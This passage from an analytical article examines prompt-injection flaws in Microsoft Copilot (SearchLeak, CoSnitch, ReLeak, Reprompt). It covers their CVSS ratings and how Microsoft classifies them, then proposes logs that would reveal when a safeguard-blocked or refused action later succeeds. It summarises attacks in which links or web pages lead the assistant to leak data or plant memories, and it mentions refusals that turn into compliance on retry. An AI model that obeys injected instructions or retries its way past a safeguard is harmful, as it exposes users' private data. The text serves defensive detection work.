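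CoSnitch received the same critical rating and a CVSS score of 8.8. It scored higher than SearchLeak because Microsoft judged that an attacker could also seriously alter data and disrupt the service. The judgment about altering data is consistent with Varonis's demonstration that a web page could change Copilot's memory. Varonis describes no attack that would make Copilot unavailable, and the score would be 8.1 if disruption were left out. Infosecurity Magazine gives a score of 8.6 for the ReLeak chain that used the code sandbox. The full public records for the other two chains had not yet appeared when the magazine published its article in December.

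None of these scores measures how often an attack works. Microsoft rated the attack complexity of both SearchLeak and CoSnitch as low, which under CVSS means that an attacker can expect repeatable success. That is reasonable for a browser that always sends a request too early, but harder to justify for the part of an attack that depends on a language model following a prompt, since neither Microsoft nor Varonis has published a success rate. CVSS has no setting for an attack that fails on most attempts but takes almost no effort to repeat.

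### Which reports Microsoft treats as vulnerabilities

Reprompt has no public score because it had no CVE number when iTnews reported on it in January. SearchLeak and CoSnitch, which also began with a link and ended in a data leak, both received CVE numbers. Reprompt and CoSnitch affected the same consumer product, so the difference between consumer and workplace versions cannot explain why CoSnitch received a number when Reprompt had none.

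Microsoft classifies both SearchLeak and CoSnitch as command injection, in which software fails to neutralise text that another component will treat as a command, and lists the effect of each as information disclosure. This suggests that Microsoft assessed what the attacker could obtain, as well as whether the model followed a stranger's instruction. Its records for the two flaws do not state a rule for when a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft says it published the records for transparency, since customers did not have to install anything.

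Rehberger argues that prompt injection has no deterministic fix, so developers should limit what an assistant can do after an injection succeeds. On that view, the outgoing web request is the flaw to repair, and a report that shows only a successful injection describes a weakness Microsoft already knows about. Such a report can still be important. For example, the planted memories described in Microsoft's February report leaked no data, but they could have influenced a user's choices for months.

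The number of CVEs is a poor measure of how many attacks researchers have found. Reprompt had no CVE in January, and Rehberger's five separate reports led to only one.

### Records that would reveal a later success

To detect that a blocked action later succeeded, an organisation needs records of both attempts and a way to connect them. An entry for the whole interaction is enough only if it lists each tool call, because one prompt can produce several calls, as in the marker-phrase test.

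| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Every tool call, with its turn, conversation and position | Whether the assistant repeated an action, and how soon |
| Each safeguard's decision, including edits, timeouts and cases where it did not run | Whether the second attempt passed a check or was never checked |
| The address before and after any edit | Whether data removed from one request appeared in another |
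| The source of the instruction, such as typed text, a link, a document or a server's reply | Whether the user or an outsider asked for the action |
| The model's refusals, with the messages before and after them | Whether a new wording or argument came before a success |
| Every change to memory, with the content that prompted it | Whether an instruction from one conversation took effect in another |

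For a flaw like Reprompt, the most important record is whether the safeguard checked each request. Without it, an investigator could see that a request went through, but not whether the safeguard had checked it and made a mistake or had never run. Refusals also need to be recorded because they often produce no tool call. If an assistant refuses a request and then complies when it is repeated, a log of actions alone would miss the refusal.

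A simple log search could look for a tool call that a safeguard blocked or edited, followed by a similar call that went through. It would find the repeated request in the marker-phrase test, but it would also flag harmless retries, such as one where a user corrects a mistyped address. It could miss data that the attacker encoded or split between requests, unless the log recorded where the data came from.

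Some of the evidence would be outside Copilot. In SearchLeak, an organisation might have a record of the browser's request to Bing, but only Microsoft could have logged Bing's request to the attacker's server. Similarly, only Microsoft could have logged the requests its background services made in ReLeak.

These logs would contain private messages and possibly the secrets that the safeguard removed. An organisation could reduce that risk by storing a keyed fingerprint of each sensitive value instead of the value. The same secret would then produce the same fingerprint in two requests, but an encoded copy would not. The organisation could check that this works by running the marker-phrase test against a server it controls and confirming that its own records show both requests.
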